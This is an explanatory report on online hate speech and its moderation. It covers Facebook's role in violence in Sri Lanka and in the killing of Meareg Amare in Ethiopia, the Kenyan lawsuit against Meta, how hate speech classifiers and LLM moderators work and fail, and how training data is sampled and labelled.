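Civil society groups complained that Facebook had largely ignored their reports of inflammatory posts. The company hired the human rights consultancy Article One to investigate. Article One reported that Facebook had "only two resource persons" to review posts in Sinhala, the language of most of the incitement, and that hate speech and rumours on the platform may have led to violence. In May 2020 Facebook apologised for its role.

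These findings are good evidence that Facebook failed to remove posts. Two people could have read only a small fraction of what Sinhala speakers published during a week of riots. An apology is weaker evidence about the violence, since a company may apologise for handling complaints badly without knowing whether better decisions would have prevented an attack. Article One's wording, "may have led", also leaves that question open.

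Crowds in Sri Lanka had attacked minorities long before social media, killing hundreds and possibly thousands of Tamils in July 1983. Some violence after the lorry driver's death was therefore likely with or without Facebook. The platform could have increased the number of rioters and spread the attacks further, because organisers could reach sympathisers in other towns within minutes. To show that it did, investigators would need evidence of how the rioters learned where to go, such as phone records or court testimony. If private messages brought most of them, hiring more Sinhala reviewers to read public posts would have made little difference.

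### The killing of Meareg Amare

War broke out in November 2020 between Ethiopia's federal government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), which ruled the northern region of Tigray. Forces from the neighbouring Amhara region fought on the government's side. Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan, taught chemistry at the university in Bahir Dar, the Amhara capital.

In October 2021, Facebook users began accusing Meareg of links with the TPLF. *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that they called him a snake and a threat to the Amhara community. Some commenters complained that the posts would only warn him, and urged others to act quickly. The posts also gave his university department and home address, according to *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’* (Goldberg, 2026). On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed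 Meareg home from the university and shot him dead outside his house.

His son, Abrham Meareg, says he reported posts to Facebook before the murder and that the company failed to remove them. He also believes its software promoted them. It should be fairly easy to verify from Facebook's records how it handled his reports. Checking whether its software promoted the posts requires data on how each one reached its readers. Gathimba describes the first post as viral, but a post can go viral because people share it, with little help from ranking.

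Facebook's owner, called Meta since October 2021, has responded that it invested heavily in moderation and removed hateful content, according to The Star's *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025). That may be true of its work as a whole but still not adequately address these posts.

### What Haugen revealed about Ethiopian languages

A few weeks before the murder, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave the US Congress internal company documents. She testified that Facebook was fuelling ethnic violence in Ethiopia and argued that the documents showed how little it had done to stop this, as Nothias recounts. Later that month she told a British parliamentary committee that Ethiopians spoke six languages and that Facebook's safety systems supported only two. Ethiopia has more than 80 languages, so Haugen was presumably counting only the largest.

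Facebook had known about the risk for some time. Gathimba notes that nearly a year before the war, the UN's then special rapporteur on freedom of expression, David Kaye, asked social media companies to set up channels through which Ethiopian groups could report dangerous posts quickly. Some Ethiopian organisations later became "trusted partners" with access to such a channel. One recalled that when it reported problematic content, Facebook staff replied that they were not "arbiters of truth".

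Gathimba also writes that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts, because removals might reduce a measure of user interaction. If so, Facebook accepted some risk of violence to protect a business target. But soft actions can include demoting a post so that it spreads less. Whether they were a poor substitute for removal depends on how much they reduced the audience, which Facebook has not disclosed.

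Facebook's limited language coverage only partly explains Meareg's case. Amharic is Ethiopia's most widely used language, and Meta said in November 2021 that it could automatically detect hate speech in Amharic. Facebook's contractor in Nairobi also had Amharic-speaking reviewers, so the posts should have been easier to catch than posts in most other Ethiopian languages. If Facebook failed to remove them after Abrham Meareg reported them, the likely reasons are a wrong decision or a delay in review.

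### The lawsuit in Kenya

Abrham Meareg sued Meta at the High Court in Nairobi on 14 December 2022. The other petitioners were Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian who works for Amnesty International in Kenya, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan human rights group. Facebook users had falsely accused Tekle of being a TPLF agent, and he says it is unsafe for him to return to Ethiopia. Amnesty is formally an interested party in the case, so it is not a neutral source on Facebook's role in Ethiopia.

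The petitioners sought about $2 billion in restitution, Fortune (2022) reported. Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder* also lists a demand that Facebook demote incitement, beginning with the emergency measures it used after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Those measures suggest the company thought software changes could slow the spread of incitement. The petitioners also want enough moderators for East and Southern Africa.

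Meta asked the court to dismiss the case without a trial. The High Court of Kenya's ruling, *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), sets out Meta's arguments. Meta, an American company, said that it had no employees in Kenya and that its outside contractor had stopped moderating there in March 2023. It argued that the events had taken place in Ethiopia, where Kenya's constitution did not apply. It also considered the case a contractual matter, because anyone who joined Facebook had agreed to bring disputes to courts in California.

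Justice Lawrence Mugambi rejected these arguments on 3 April 2025. He ruled that the court could consider whether moderators in Kenya might have acted, or failed to act, in ways that affected human rights in other countries. He also ruled that the case raised questions important enough for a panel of at least three judges, to be appointed by the chief justice.

Mugambi's ruling was about whether the case could proceed, although some campaigners treat it as a judgment against Facebook's software. He did not decide whether the petitioners' account of the facts was true, and Kenyan judges dismiss a case at this stage only if it is plainly hopeless. His reason for accepting jurisdiction also fits the complaint about removal better than the one about amplification, because the moderators worked in Nairobi, while Meta could argue that its engineers designed the ranking system elsewhere. The petitioners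 reply that the system recommended hateful posts to people in Kenya too.

The court was due to hear Meta's objections on 12 November 2026 to new evidence that the petitioners wanted to add. The outcome had not been reported by early December. Four years after the lawsuit began, no court had decided whether Facebook contributed to Meareg's death.

### Would Meareg have lived?

This question is narrower than whether Facebook fuelled the war, and may be answerable. The posts identified one man, some readers called for action against him, and gunmen killed him three weeks later. That sequence is stronger evidence than a nationwide rise in hateful posts because it connects the speech to the victim.

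But Meareg was a prominent Tigrayan in a region at war with Tigray, and his colleagues and neighbours knew who he was. The killers followed him from the university, so they may not have needed the address posted on Facebook. Someone who already wanted to kill him could also have written or encouraged the posts. Data on how many people saw the posts cannot show whether the killers, or whoever sent them, chose Meareg because of what they had read, but their phones, accounts or testimony could.

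Removing the posts promptly could have reduced the number of people urging an attack, even if the killers already knew about him. It could not have undone what earlier readers had learned. Rest of World's *AI moderation is no match for hate speech in Ethiopian languages* (2023) similarly concludes that it is difficult to know how much difference better moderation would have made in the wider conflict in Tigray.

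Shutting Facebook down would have caused other problems. In December 2021 Meta's Oversight Board cited experts who said that Ethiopian media carried little or no news from the areas affected by the conflict, and that people used Facebook to find out what was happening there. A shutdown might have spared a Tigrayan family in Bahir Dar some threats but also left them without a source of warnings.

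## How does a text classifier detect hate speech?

A text classifier turns a post into numbers, combines them into a score and flags the post if the score passes a threshold. The simplest classifiers look for particular words, while the newest take a written policy as input and apply it to the post. All of them classify open insults more reliably than quotations, allusions and local slang. Because hateful posts are rare, most of the posts flagged by a classifier can be false alarms even if its error rate is low.

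Suppose a Kelsh user writes: "Sweep the Dovari rats out of our market." Each of the four main methods processes this post differently.

### Word lists

A word list flags any post that contains a listed term, so a list that includes "rats" flags the example. The method needs only people who know the local insults, costs almost nothing to run, and makes it obvious why a post was flagged.

The same list would wrongly flag "Rats got into the grain store" and "Stop calling the Dovari rats". Facebook made this kind of error when it removed Burmese posts about chairs and chickpeas. The list would also miss "r4ts" and any insult nobody had added. Fasching and Lelkes (2025) note in *Model-Dependent Moderation* that early keyword systems had very low recall on real posts.

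### Logistic regression on word counts

Logistic regression gives each word a weight instead of treating every listed word as proof. The program learns the weights from labelled posts, raising those of words that are more common in hateful ones. It then scores a new post with this formula:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is the number of times a word appears, each w is that word's weight, and b is a starting value, usually low because most posts are harmless. Suppose b is −3 and the weights are 0.8 for "sweep", 1.0 for "Dovari", 2.0 for "rats", 0.5 for "out", −0.3 for "market" and zero for the rest. For the example post:

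z = −3 + 0.8 + 1.0 + 2.0 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.0

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would flag the post. But it would give the same score to "The Dovari sweep rats out of our market", a harmless remark about pest control, because both contain the same words. Counting pairs of words, such as "Dovari rats", would help, but most pairs are rare, so the classifier would need many more examples.

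The classifier gives "Dovari" a positive weight because many of the training posts that mention Dovari are hateful. This weight also raises the score of every harmless post that names them. A word that never appeared in training has no weight, so a new insult does not raise a post's score.

The method needs a few thousand labelled posts and runs on an ordinary laptop. It can work well on posts similar to those it was trained on. *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task* (Vaičiukynas, Danėnas and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2017 benchmark on which logistic regression achieved an F1 of 0.90, the best of several traditional methods. However, it often confused hate speech with language that was offensive but not hateful.

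### Fine-tuned transformers

A transformer is a neural network that takes word order and context into account. It splits a post into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network adjusts each token's numbers according to the other tokens in the post, so "rats" ends up with different numbers in an insult than in a remark about pest control. A final step, much like logistic regression, turns the adjusted numbers into a score.

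Developers first pretrain the model on a large amount of unlabelled text by hiding words and making it predict them. XLM-R, one widely used model, learned this way from text in about 100 languages. Researchers then fine-tune the model by training it further on posts that people have labelled as hateful or not.

Fine-tuning usually takes thousands of labelled posts and a graphics processor, after which scoring each post takes little computation. A less demanding method leaves the pretrained model unchanged and feeds the numbers it produces for each post into a small separate classifier. Vaičiukynas and colleagues reached 81% accuracy in Lithuanian this way, and compressing the output to 64 numbers per post made little difference.

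A fine-tuned transformer would probably score the insult higher than the pest-control remark if its training posts included similar insults. The model also learns the annotators' definition of hate speech. *HatePrism* (Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues, 2025) found that only 16% of the dataset papers it examined aligned with national regulations, and 8% with the rules of the platforms that supplied the posts.

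### Why some scripts split badly

Most language models build their tokens with a method called byte pair encoding. It starts with single bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and repeatedly joins the pair that most often appears side by side. Common English words become single tokens, while words from languages with little training text stay split into several tokens.

Some scripts have an additional problem. In Nepali, Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, many vowels are marks attached to a consonant, and the Unicode standard classes these marks separately from letters. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, used a rule that defined a word as an unbroken run of letters, so it cut words at every vowel mark. Byte pair encoding cannot join pieces across those cuts. Many later models copied the rule. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, measured the average number of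 tokens per word on matching texts:

| Model | Nepali | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10.97 | 1.28 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 6.98 | 1.24 |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.57 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3 | 3.76 | 1.24 |
| GPT-4o | 2.32 | 1.23 |

More training data does not solve the problem. When Regmi and colleagues raised the Nepali share of a tokenizer's training text from 5% to 95%, the number of tokens per Nepali word changed by only 1.7%. Changing the tokenizer's rule to accept vowel marks reduced that number from 4.78 to 1.58, though English then needed about 2% more tokens. XLM-R avoids the problem because its tokenizer does not use the rule.

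Splitting a word into fragments makes its meaning harder to learn. A small language model with the corrected rule predicted Nepali text better than one without it, but the researchers did not test hate speech detection. The gap between languages is shrinking. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) cites a 2023 finding that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others for the same content. In its own comparison, Google's Gemma 3 fitted 5.5 times as much Hindi text into each token as GPT-2 did.

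### LLMs with a written policy

An LLM can apply the written policy directly. If the policy bans comparing ethnic groups to animals, a capable model should flag the example and name the rule. It should also classify the pest-control remark as harmless.

This method needs no labelled posts for training, though the operator still needs some to check the results. A platform can change its rules by editing the policy text instead of having thousands of posts relabelled. The result for the petrol post, which contains no insult, would depend heavily on the policy. The post would break a rule against unfounded claims that a group is planning an attack, but not one against dehumanising language.

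The main drawback is that the model has to process the policy along with every post. With a 2,000-token policy and posts of about 25 tokens, a million posts require roughly 2 billion tokens. Many platforms would therefore want a cheaper classifier to screen posts first. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) cites research that found tenfold differences between languages in the cost of processing the same content. The difference is much smaller when short posts are processed with a long policy, because most of the tokens are in the policy. At Qwen2.5's rates, a 20-word Nepali post takes about 131 tokens instead of 25, which adds about 5% to the total.

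An LLM usually receives only the text of a post, so it has no information about who wrote it or what happened locally that day unless someone adds this to the prompt. Small changes to the prompt can also affect the answer. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) cites research in which even capitalisation and punctuation affected how well models classified text.

### Transfer from one language to another

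Most labelled data is in English. *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity* (Shahi and Majchrzak, 2025) reviewed 140 publications and found that English appeared in the datasets more than 100 times, while many other languages appeared only once or twice. Developers therefore often train a classifier in one language and use it in another.

A multilingual model can learn to detect hate speech in one language and then detect it in another because it represents words with similar meanings by similar numbers, whatever the language. If it learns from English posts that calling people rats is hateful, it can recognise the same insult in Kelsh, provided that its pretraining included enough Kelsh text.

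In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) tested how well a model trained to detect hate speech in one language detects it in another. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 on each of 14 languages and tested every copy on all 14. The Urdu model had an F1 score of 85 out of 100 on Hindi, which is closely related to Urdu. The English model scored 78 on French and 69 on German, but the Bengali model scored only 42 on German and the Chinese model 38 on Arabic. About half the posts in most of the test sets were hateful, so these scores would be lower on a live platform, where hateful posts are rarer.

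Similarity between the languages was the best predictor of success, but the correlation was moderate (0.46). Adding more languages did not always help. When the researchers trained one model on all 14, its F1 for Persian was 16 points lower than when they trained on a single language. Training on a small group of languages that transferred well to each other gave better results.

Bokaei and colleagues read some of the posts to see what was lost. A model trained on Persian detected a French post telling a "filthy race" to die. A model trained on Spanish detected crude insults against feminists in Chinese, but missed a post that blamed women for the downfall of a Tang dynasty emperor. The Urdu model often missed sarcasm in Bengali. These are selected examples, so they do not show how common each error was.

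The pattern makes sense because a local slur gets its meaning from local events. In most of the text a model learns from, *madoadoa* means ordinary spots, and a set of English hate speech would not teach the model that the word became a threat in Kenya. To learn this, the model would need labelled Kenyan posts or a policy that explained the term.

### Choosing a threshold

Someone has to set a threshold, the score at which the system acts. Logistic regression gave the example post 0.73, so a threshold of 0.5 would catch it but a threshold of 0.9 would not. A lower threshold catches more hateful posts but also flags more harmless ones. A platform can also set two thresholds, a high one for automatic removal and a lower one for human review.

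Scores from different systems are not comparable. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from their tests that OpenAI's moderation service flagged posts scoring above about 0.40, while the service from the French company Mistral used a threshold of about 0.629. If a post scored 0.5 on both, only OpenAI's service would flag it.

### Why most flagged posts can be harmless

Three numbers determine a classifier's precision: the base rate p, the recall r, and the false-positive rate f, which is the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags. Among N posts, pN are hateful, and the classifier correctly flags prN of them. The other (1 − p)N posts are harmless, and it wrongly flags (1 − p)fN of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels out N, which leaves:

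precision = pr ÷ (pr + (1 − p)f)

If 2,000 of 1,000,000 posts are hateful, a classifier with 80% recall correctly flags 1,600 of them. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,980 of the 998,000 harmless posts. Precision is 1,600 ÷ 11,580, or about 14%, so roughly six out of every seven flagged posts are harmless. Reviewing all the flagged posts at one minute each would take a person 193 hours.

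The table shows how a different threshold might change the result. The recall and false-positive rates are invented, but the trade-off is typical.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Hateful posts missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% | 1,900 | 49,900 | 100 | 4% |
| Medium | 80% | 1% | 1,600 | 9,980 | 400 | 14% |
| High | 50% | 0.05% | 1,000 | 499 | 1,000 | 67% |

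To reach 90% precision while catching 80% of the hateful posts, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one in 5,600 harmless posts. Automatic removal is therefore much harder to justify than using the same classifier to choose posts for human review.

Precision also changes with events. If a rumour made hateful posts ten times as common, the classifier with the medium threshold would make 16,000 correct flags and 9,800 false ones, raising its precision to 62%. The improvement might be smaller, because people would also post more news reports and condemnations that quote the hateful words, which classifiers often misclassify.

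### What classifiers confuse

An overall F1 score does not show which kinds of post a classifier gets wrong. To identify these errors, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) created *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short English posts divided into 29 tests, each covering one ability. They chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 staff at organisations that deal with online hate. Many of the harmless posts closely resemble hateful ones.

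They tested Perspective, a moderation tool from Google, and two fine-tuned versions of BERT, an early transformer. The table gives the share of posts that each classified correctly in six of the tests.

| Type of post | Correct label | BERT models | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | Hateful | 76–87% | 100% |
| Hateful word with spaces between letters | Hateful | 38–44% | 74% |
| Neutral mention of a group | Not hateful | 21–59% | 84% |
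| Reclaimed slur | Not hateful | 33–40% | 28% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | Not hateful | 27–33% | 16% |
| Negation, such as "No [group] deserves to die" | Not hateful | 12–13% | 4% |

Guessing at random would get about half the posts right. Scores far below that suggest that the models were relying on hateful words and ignoring how the rest of the sentence used them. A fourth system, SiftNinja, correctly left 80% of the posts that quoted hate to condemn it unflagged, but only because it flagged very little. It missed more than 95% of the direct threats.

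In *Multilingual HateCheck*, Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) extended the tests to ten more languages. They fine-tuned a version of XLM-R on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts. It had an F1 of 84.7 out of 100 on ordinary Spanish test data, but only 69.5 on the Spanish functional tests. The model had not been trained on labelled posts in Arabic or Hindi. Among posts that quoted hate to condemn it, the model correctly classified only 10% in Arabic and 17% in Hindi as non-hateful. The researchers left out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages had no direct equivalents.

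These models are now old, but newer ones share some of their weaknesses. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) ran similar tests on newer LLMs in Southeast Asian languages, and the models still had trouble with quoted hate and negation. Fine-tuning reduced several of the gaps but didn't close them. In a divided society, a system with these weaknesses may remove posts by people who are trying to calm others down.

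Reclaimed slurs are also difficult to classify because members of a group may use a slur for themselves with affection or pride, so its meaning depends on who is speaking. Chance and Chang tested eight LLM-based systems on 300 English posts containing one of three slurs, which members of the relevant communities had labelled as reclaimed or derogatory. Agreement between the systems and the community labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lowest for the slur against Black people.

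Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt improved results for four systems and worsened them for two. The other two had fixed policies that the prompt could not change. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, improved the most, but it also gave lower scores to derogatory posts, so it would miss more real abuse. When models explained their decisions, they repeated words from the definitions whichever label they chose. The general-purpose models tested included GPT-4o and Llama 3, so newer ones may do better.

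### How much LLM moderators disagree

Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems using more than 1.3 million artificial English sentences about 125 groups. The systems included LLMs such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and Perspective. The sentences followed templates, so the researchers could change the group and keep everything else the same.

Average scores for the same hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 with Perspective to 0.94 with Mistral's moderation service. The systems disagreed more about groups defined by education, class or political views than about the most severe slurs. Average scores for sentences attacking Christians ranged from 0.59 to 0.97.

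Positive sentences containing slurs, such as "All [slur] are great people", produced some of the largest differences between systems. When the slur targeted Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave average scores of 0.86 to 1.00, while OpenAI's moderation service gave 0.02 to 0.14. Mistral's service gave positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan more than 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03. Some systems seem to react mainly to the group or the slur, and others to the tone of the sentence.

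Part of this disagreement is about what hate speech means. The researchers deliberately gave the LLMs no definition, so each applied its own. People given no definition would also disagree about whether praising the Klan is hateful. The models date from 2024, and artificial sentences lack the context that might settle a real case.

A shared policy may make decisions more consistent. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers gave newer models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, and the models usually chose the same label. When two models disagreed on the label, they also tended to cite different rules. For Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5, the correlation between the rules they cited was 0.87 when they agreed and 0.48 when they disagreed.

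The two studies used different posts and models, so comparing them does not show how much of the improvement came from the policy. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they classify local speech correctly. If none of them has learned what *madoadoa* meant in Kenya, they may all label a post about removing the spots as harmless.

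## How are training examples collected and labelled, and what goes wrong?

Researchers usually search for posts that contain insults or controversial terms, then ask annotators to label the results. Searching this way makes hate look more common than it is, and a classifier trained on the results can learn to detect a topic or an author instead of hate. The labels also depend on the instructions and on who the annotators are. In a divided society, annotators often belong to the groups in conflict.

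### Why researchers search by keyword

A random sample would avoid some of these problems, but annotators would spend most of their time on harmless posts. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. At 0.5%, annotators would have to read about 200,000 tweets to find 1,000 abusive ones. Some teams do label representative samples of Twitter, mainly for testing.

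Suppose a million posts from the region where the Kelsh and the Dovari live include 10,000 hateful ones. A researcher searches for 50 known insults, which appear in 6,000 of the hateful posts and 9,000 harmless ones. Of the 15,000 posts returned, 40% are hateful, compared with 1% of the original million. The other 4,000 hateful posts never reach an annotator. They include the petrol post, which contains no insult, and any post with a slur the researcher had not heard of. A test set from the same search would not reveal the gap, because it would be missing those posts too.

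### Football, names and a single author

Wiegand and colleagues compared six frequently cited datasets, in which the share of abusive posts ranged from 9.6% to 58.1%. One of the most widely used, which Waseem and Hovy published in 2016, contains 16,165 tweets found through keyword searches. Many of its sexist tweets are about women who commentate on football, so "commentator", "football" and "announcer" are among the ten words most strongly associated with abuse in the dataset.

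Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the dataset and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but the researchers read the tweets and found that no more than about 5% were abusive.

Names can have the same effect. In another dataset, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" were in abusive posts. In a third, common Arabic names such as Nahid were strongly associated with abuse. This is a particular danger where a surname reveals someone's ethnic group.

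A few users can also dominate a dataset. One account wrote 99% of the racist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy data, and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier could get a high score by recognising one person's topics and phrasing, then fail on tweets by other people.

Testing a classifier on a dataset it wasn't trained on exposes some of these problems. Wiegand and colleagues used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for abusive and harmless posts, so guessing would usually score 50 out of 100 or less. The classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy data scored 80.5 on tweets from the same dataset but only 53.0 to 61.7 on the other five datasets. Classifiers trained on datasets closer to a random sample did better. One trained on Wikipedia comments scored 85.8 on one of the Twitter datasets, almost as high as one trained on that dataset (87.3).

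Sampling may not explain the whole difference, since the datasets also came from different websites and their creators defined abuse differently. But the pattern is common. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2021), in *Hate Speech Detection is not as Easy as you may Think*, also conclude that the almost perfect results in the literature hold only within particular datasets.

Researchers can limit the number of posts from each author, or add random posts that contain the suspect words. Adding ordinary tweets about football, for example, would weaken the link between football and abuse. Neither remedy adds the hateful posts that the search missed. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021) argue in *Implicitly abusive language* that the design of existing datasets makes it hard for classifiers to learn to detect abuse that contains no abusive words.

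### How to measure agreement

Several people usually label each post so that researchers can check whether they agree. Suppose two people label the same 100 posts. Each marks 10 as hateful, but they choose only five of the same posts:

| | Second person: hateful | Second person: not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| First person: hateful | 5 | 5 |
| First person: not hateful | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 posts, or 90%. This sounds high, but most posts are harmless, so two people who marked 10 posts each at random would also agree on most of them. Both would choose "hateful" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of posts and "not hateful" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, which makes chance agreement 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the real agreement exceeds this:

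kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Researchers often describe 0.44 as moderate, although these two people agreed on only five of the 15 posts that either of them considered hateful.

Other versions of kappa define chance differently. Fleiss' kappa works for more than two annotators. Randolph's kappa assumes that someone guessing would use every label equally often, so with two labels, chance agreement is always 50%. For the same 100 posts, it gives (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. The labels in a dataset with a kappa of 0.80 may therefore be no more reliable than those in a dataset with a kappa of 0.44.

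Agreement between labellers also depends on which posts are chosen, because open threats are easier to agree on than sarcasm. Labellers who share a prejudice can agree and still be wrong, because they make the same mistakes.

### When is disagreement a mistake?

Two annotators may disagree about the petrol post because they define hate speech differently. If the instructions classify unfounded accusations of planned violence as hateful, the annotator who labels the post harmless has made a mistake. If the annotators were asked only for their personal opinions, both have answered correctly.

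*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) recommends that researchers choose in advance between two kinds of annotation. In "prescriptive" annotation, everyone applies one written definition, and disagreement means that someone has misapplied it or that it is unclear. In "descriptive" annotation, people give their own views, and disagreement is part of the result. Many existing datasets fit neither description, because their annotators received too little guidance to apply one definition consistently, but the researchers still reduced the answers for each example to a single label.

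Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had all of them label the same 200 tweets.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the definition with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition made no difference. People who received it seem to have relied on their own opinions, just like people who were asked for their opinions. The detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement, which shows that people applied the rules consistently but not that the rules were good.

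Guidelines and training do not always lead labellers to agree. In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen, 2026), five Danish students labelled English-language tweets, mostly about American politics. The students practised on 200 tweets and discussed their disagreements with the researchers, but their agreement on hate was only 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa.

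A company that wants software to enforce its rules needs prescriptive labels, as *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) also advises. Descriptive labels are better for learning who considers a post hateful, but they are expensive because researchers may need dozens or hundreds of people to label each post to represent a population's views. Röttger and colleagues cite a project that collected opinions from 641 people but could cover only 15 posts.

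### Bias against a dialect

The best-known evidence that annotators can misjudge another group's speech comes from the United States. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined several widely used datasets and found that tweets with features of African American English, a variety many Black Americans speak, tended to have higher toxicity ratings. Classifiers trained on the data were up to twice as likely to label these tweets offensive as they were other tweets. The same was true of tweets by self-identified African Americans.

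A higher rate in one set of tweets does not by itself prove bias, because that set might contain more abuse. Sap and colleagues attribute the difference to annotators who were insensitive to dialect. Outsiders may mistake a friendly word, such as a reclaimed slur, for an insult. Sap and colleagues suggested reminding annotators of a tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race. According to Röttger and colleagues, these reminders reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

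In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in the classifiers trained on each. Later research cited by Röttger and colleagues found that non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. In another project, young adults and people who identified as LGBTQ+ were more likely than others to rate randomly chosen comments as toxic. Changing the annotators can therefore change the labels even if the posts and instructions stay the same.

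### Three attempts to label Amharic tweets

*Hate Speech Detection and Analysis for Low-Resource Languages* (Ayele, 2025) describes several attempts to build datasets in Amharic. For the first, the research team selected 5,400 tweets from June of each year from 2018 to 2022, months in which Ethiopia experienced assassinations, massacres and a disputed election. Three workers on Toloka, a website where people do small tasks for pay, labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive, normal or unsure.

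The 579 workers, from 27 countries, received $0.10 for every 15 tweets they labelled. In one batch, the average task took just over five minutes, so the pay was about $1.16 an hour. The team hid tweets with known answers among the others to catch careless workers, and banned 154 people from the project. Some seemed to be relying on Google Translate. When the team tried accepting only workers in Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates, nobody started the task for about two days.

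Fleiss' kappa was 0.34. For 801 tweets, the three workers gave three different labels, so the team asked a fourth person. That still left 134 with four different labels. One of these tweets simply reported that a woman had been elected to chair a political party.

Even unanimous labels could be wrong. All three workers marked "Stop genocide targeting the Amharas!!" as hateful. Another tweet said there would be no peace until the "musketeers" were gone from Oromia and Ethiopia, and all three marked it as normal. "Musketeers" is a translation of the Amharic word *neftegna*, a hostile name for Amharas.

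For a second dataset, the team trained native speakers and supervised them directly. They started with 3.8 million tweets from October 2020 to November 2021, which included the first year of the war in Tigray. Removing retweets and tweets in other languages left 902,000, of which 153,000 contained at least one term from a list of 102 hateful and 65 offensive words. The hateful terms included the initials of the Oromo Liberation Front, a political organisation, so a classifier could learn to associate the group's name with hate, as the earlier one did with football. To reduce this problem, the team drew 30% of each main batch from tweets that contained no listed terms.

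Two people labelled each of the 15,100 tweets, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48, and a third made the final decision. The best classifier reached an F1 of 72 out of 100, compared with 50 for the crowdsourced data. Better annotators may explain some of the improvement, but the higher-scoring classifier also had almost three times as many examples and three categories instead of four.

The best classifier's labels differed from the annotators' on 467 of 1,501 test tweets. Three experts then reviewed a quarter of these apparent errors. They blamed the annotators for 28.8% and could not judge another 7.6% without more context. If the reviewed quarter was typical, the annotators had mislabelled about 135 of the test tweets, or 9%, not counting any that the classifier also got wrong.

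A third dataset contains about 8,300 tweets from 2022 and early 2023. Eleven annotators from different ethnic and religious backgrounds labelled them, with five assigned to each tweet. All five agreed on only 39% of the tweets, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.49.

### When annotators belong to the groups in conflict

The labels on the genocide tweet might reflect hostility to Amharas, or the crowd workers might have seen the word "genocide" and read no further. Ayele gives the workers' countries and average age but not their ethnicity, so readers can't check which explanation is right.

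In a divided society, labelling posts by majority vote can build one side's view into the software. Suppose that 80% of annotators are Kelsh and 20% are Dovari, as in the population, and they are asked to label "The Dovari should go back where they came from." Kelsh annotators consider this a political opinion, while Dovari annotators consider it a threat of expulsion. If three annotators chosen at random label each post, about 90% of posts like this one will have a Kelsh majority and be labelled harmless.

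If every annotator were Kelsh, kappa would be higher and the dataset would appear more reliable, so kappa would not reveal the problem. Researchers may learn more from low agreement between the two groups than from high agreement within one of them.

Röttger and colleagues recommend a diverse group of annotators even when everyone must apply the same definition. Researchers should also keep each person's labels, because a single majority label hides any split between groups. Ayele's third dataset has enough labels per tweet to check for such a split, but with only 11 annotators, one unusually strict person could make a whole ethnic group look strict.

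Another check is to show annotators pairs of posts that differ only in the group they mention. If Kelsh annotators label "The Dovari are thieves" harmless but "The Kelsh are thieves" hateful, they are applying different rules to the two groups.

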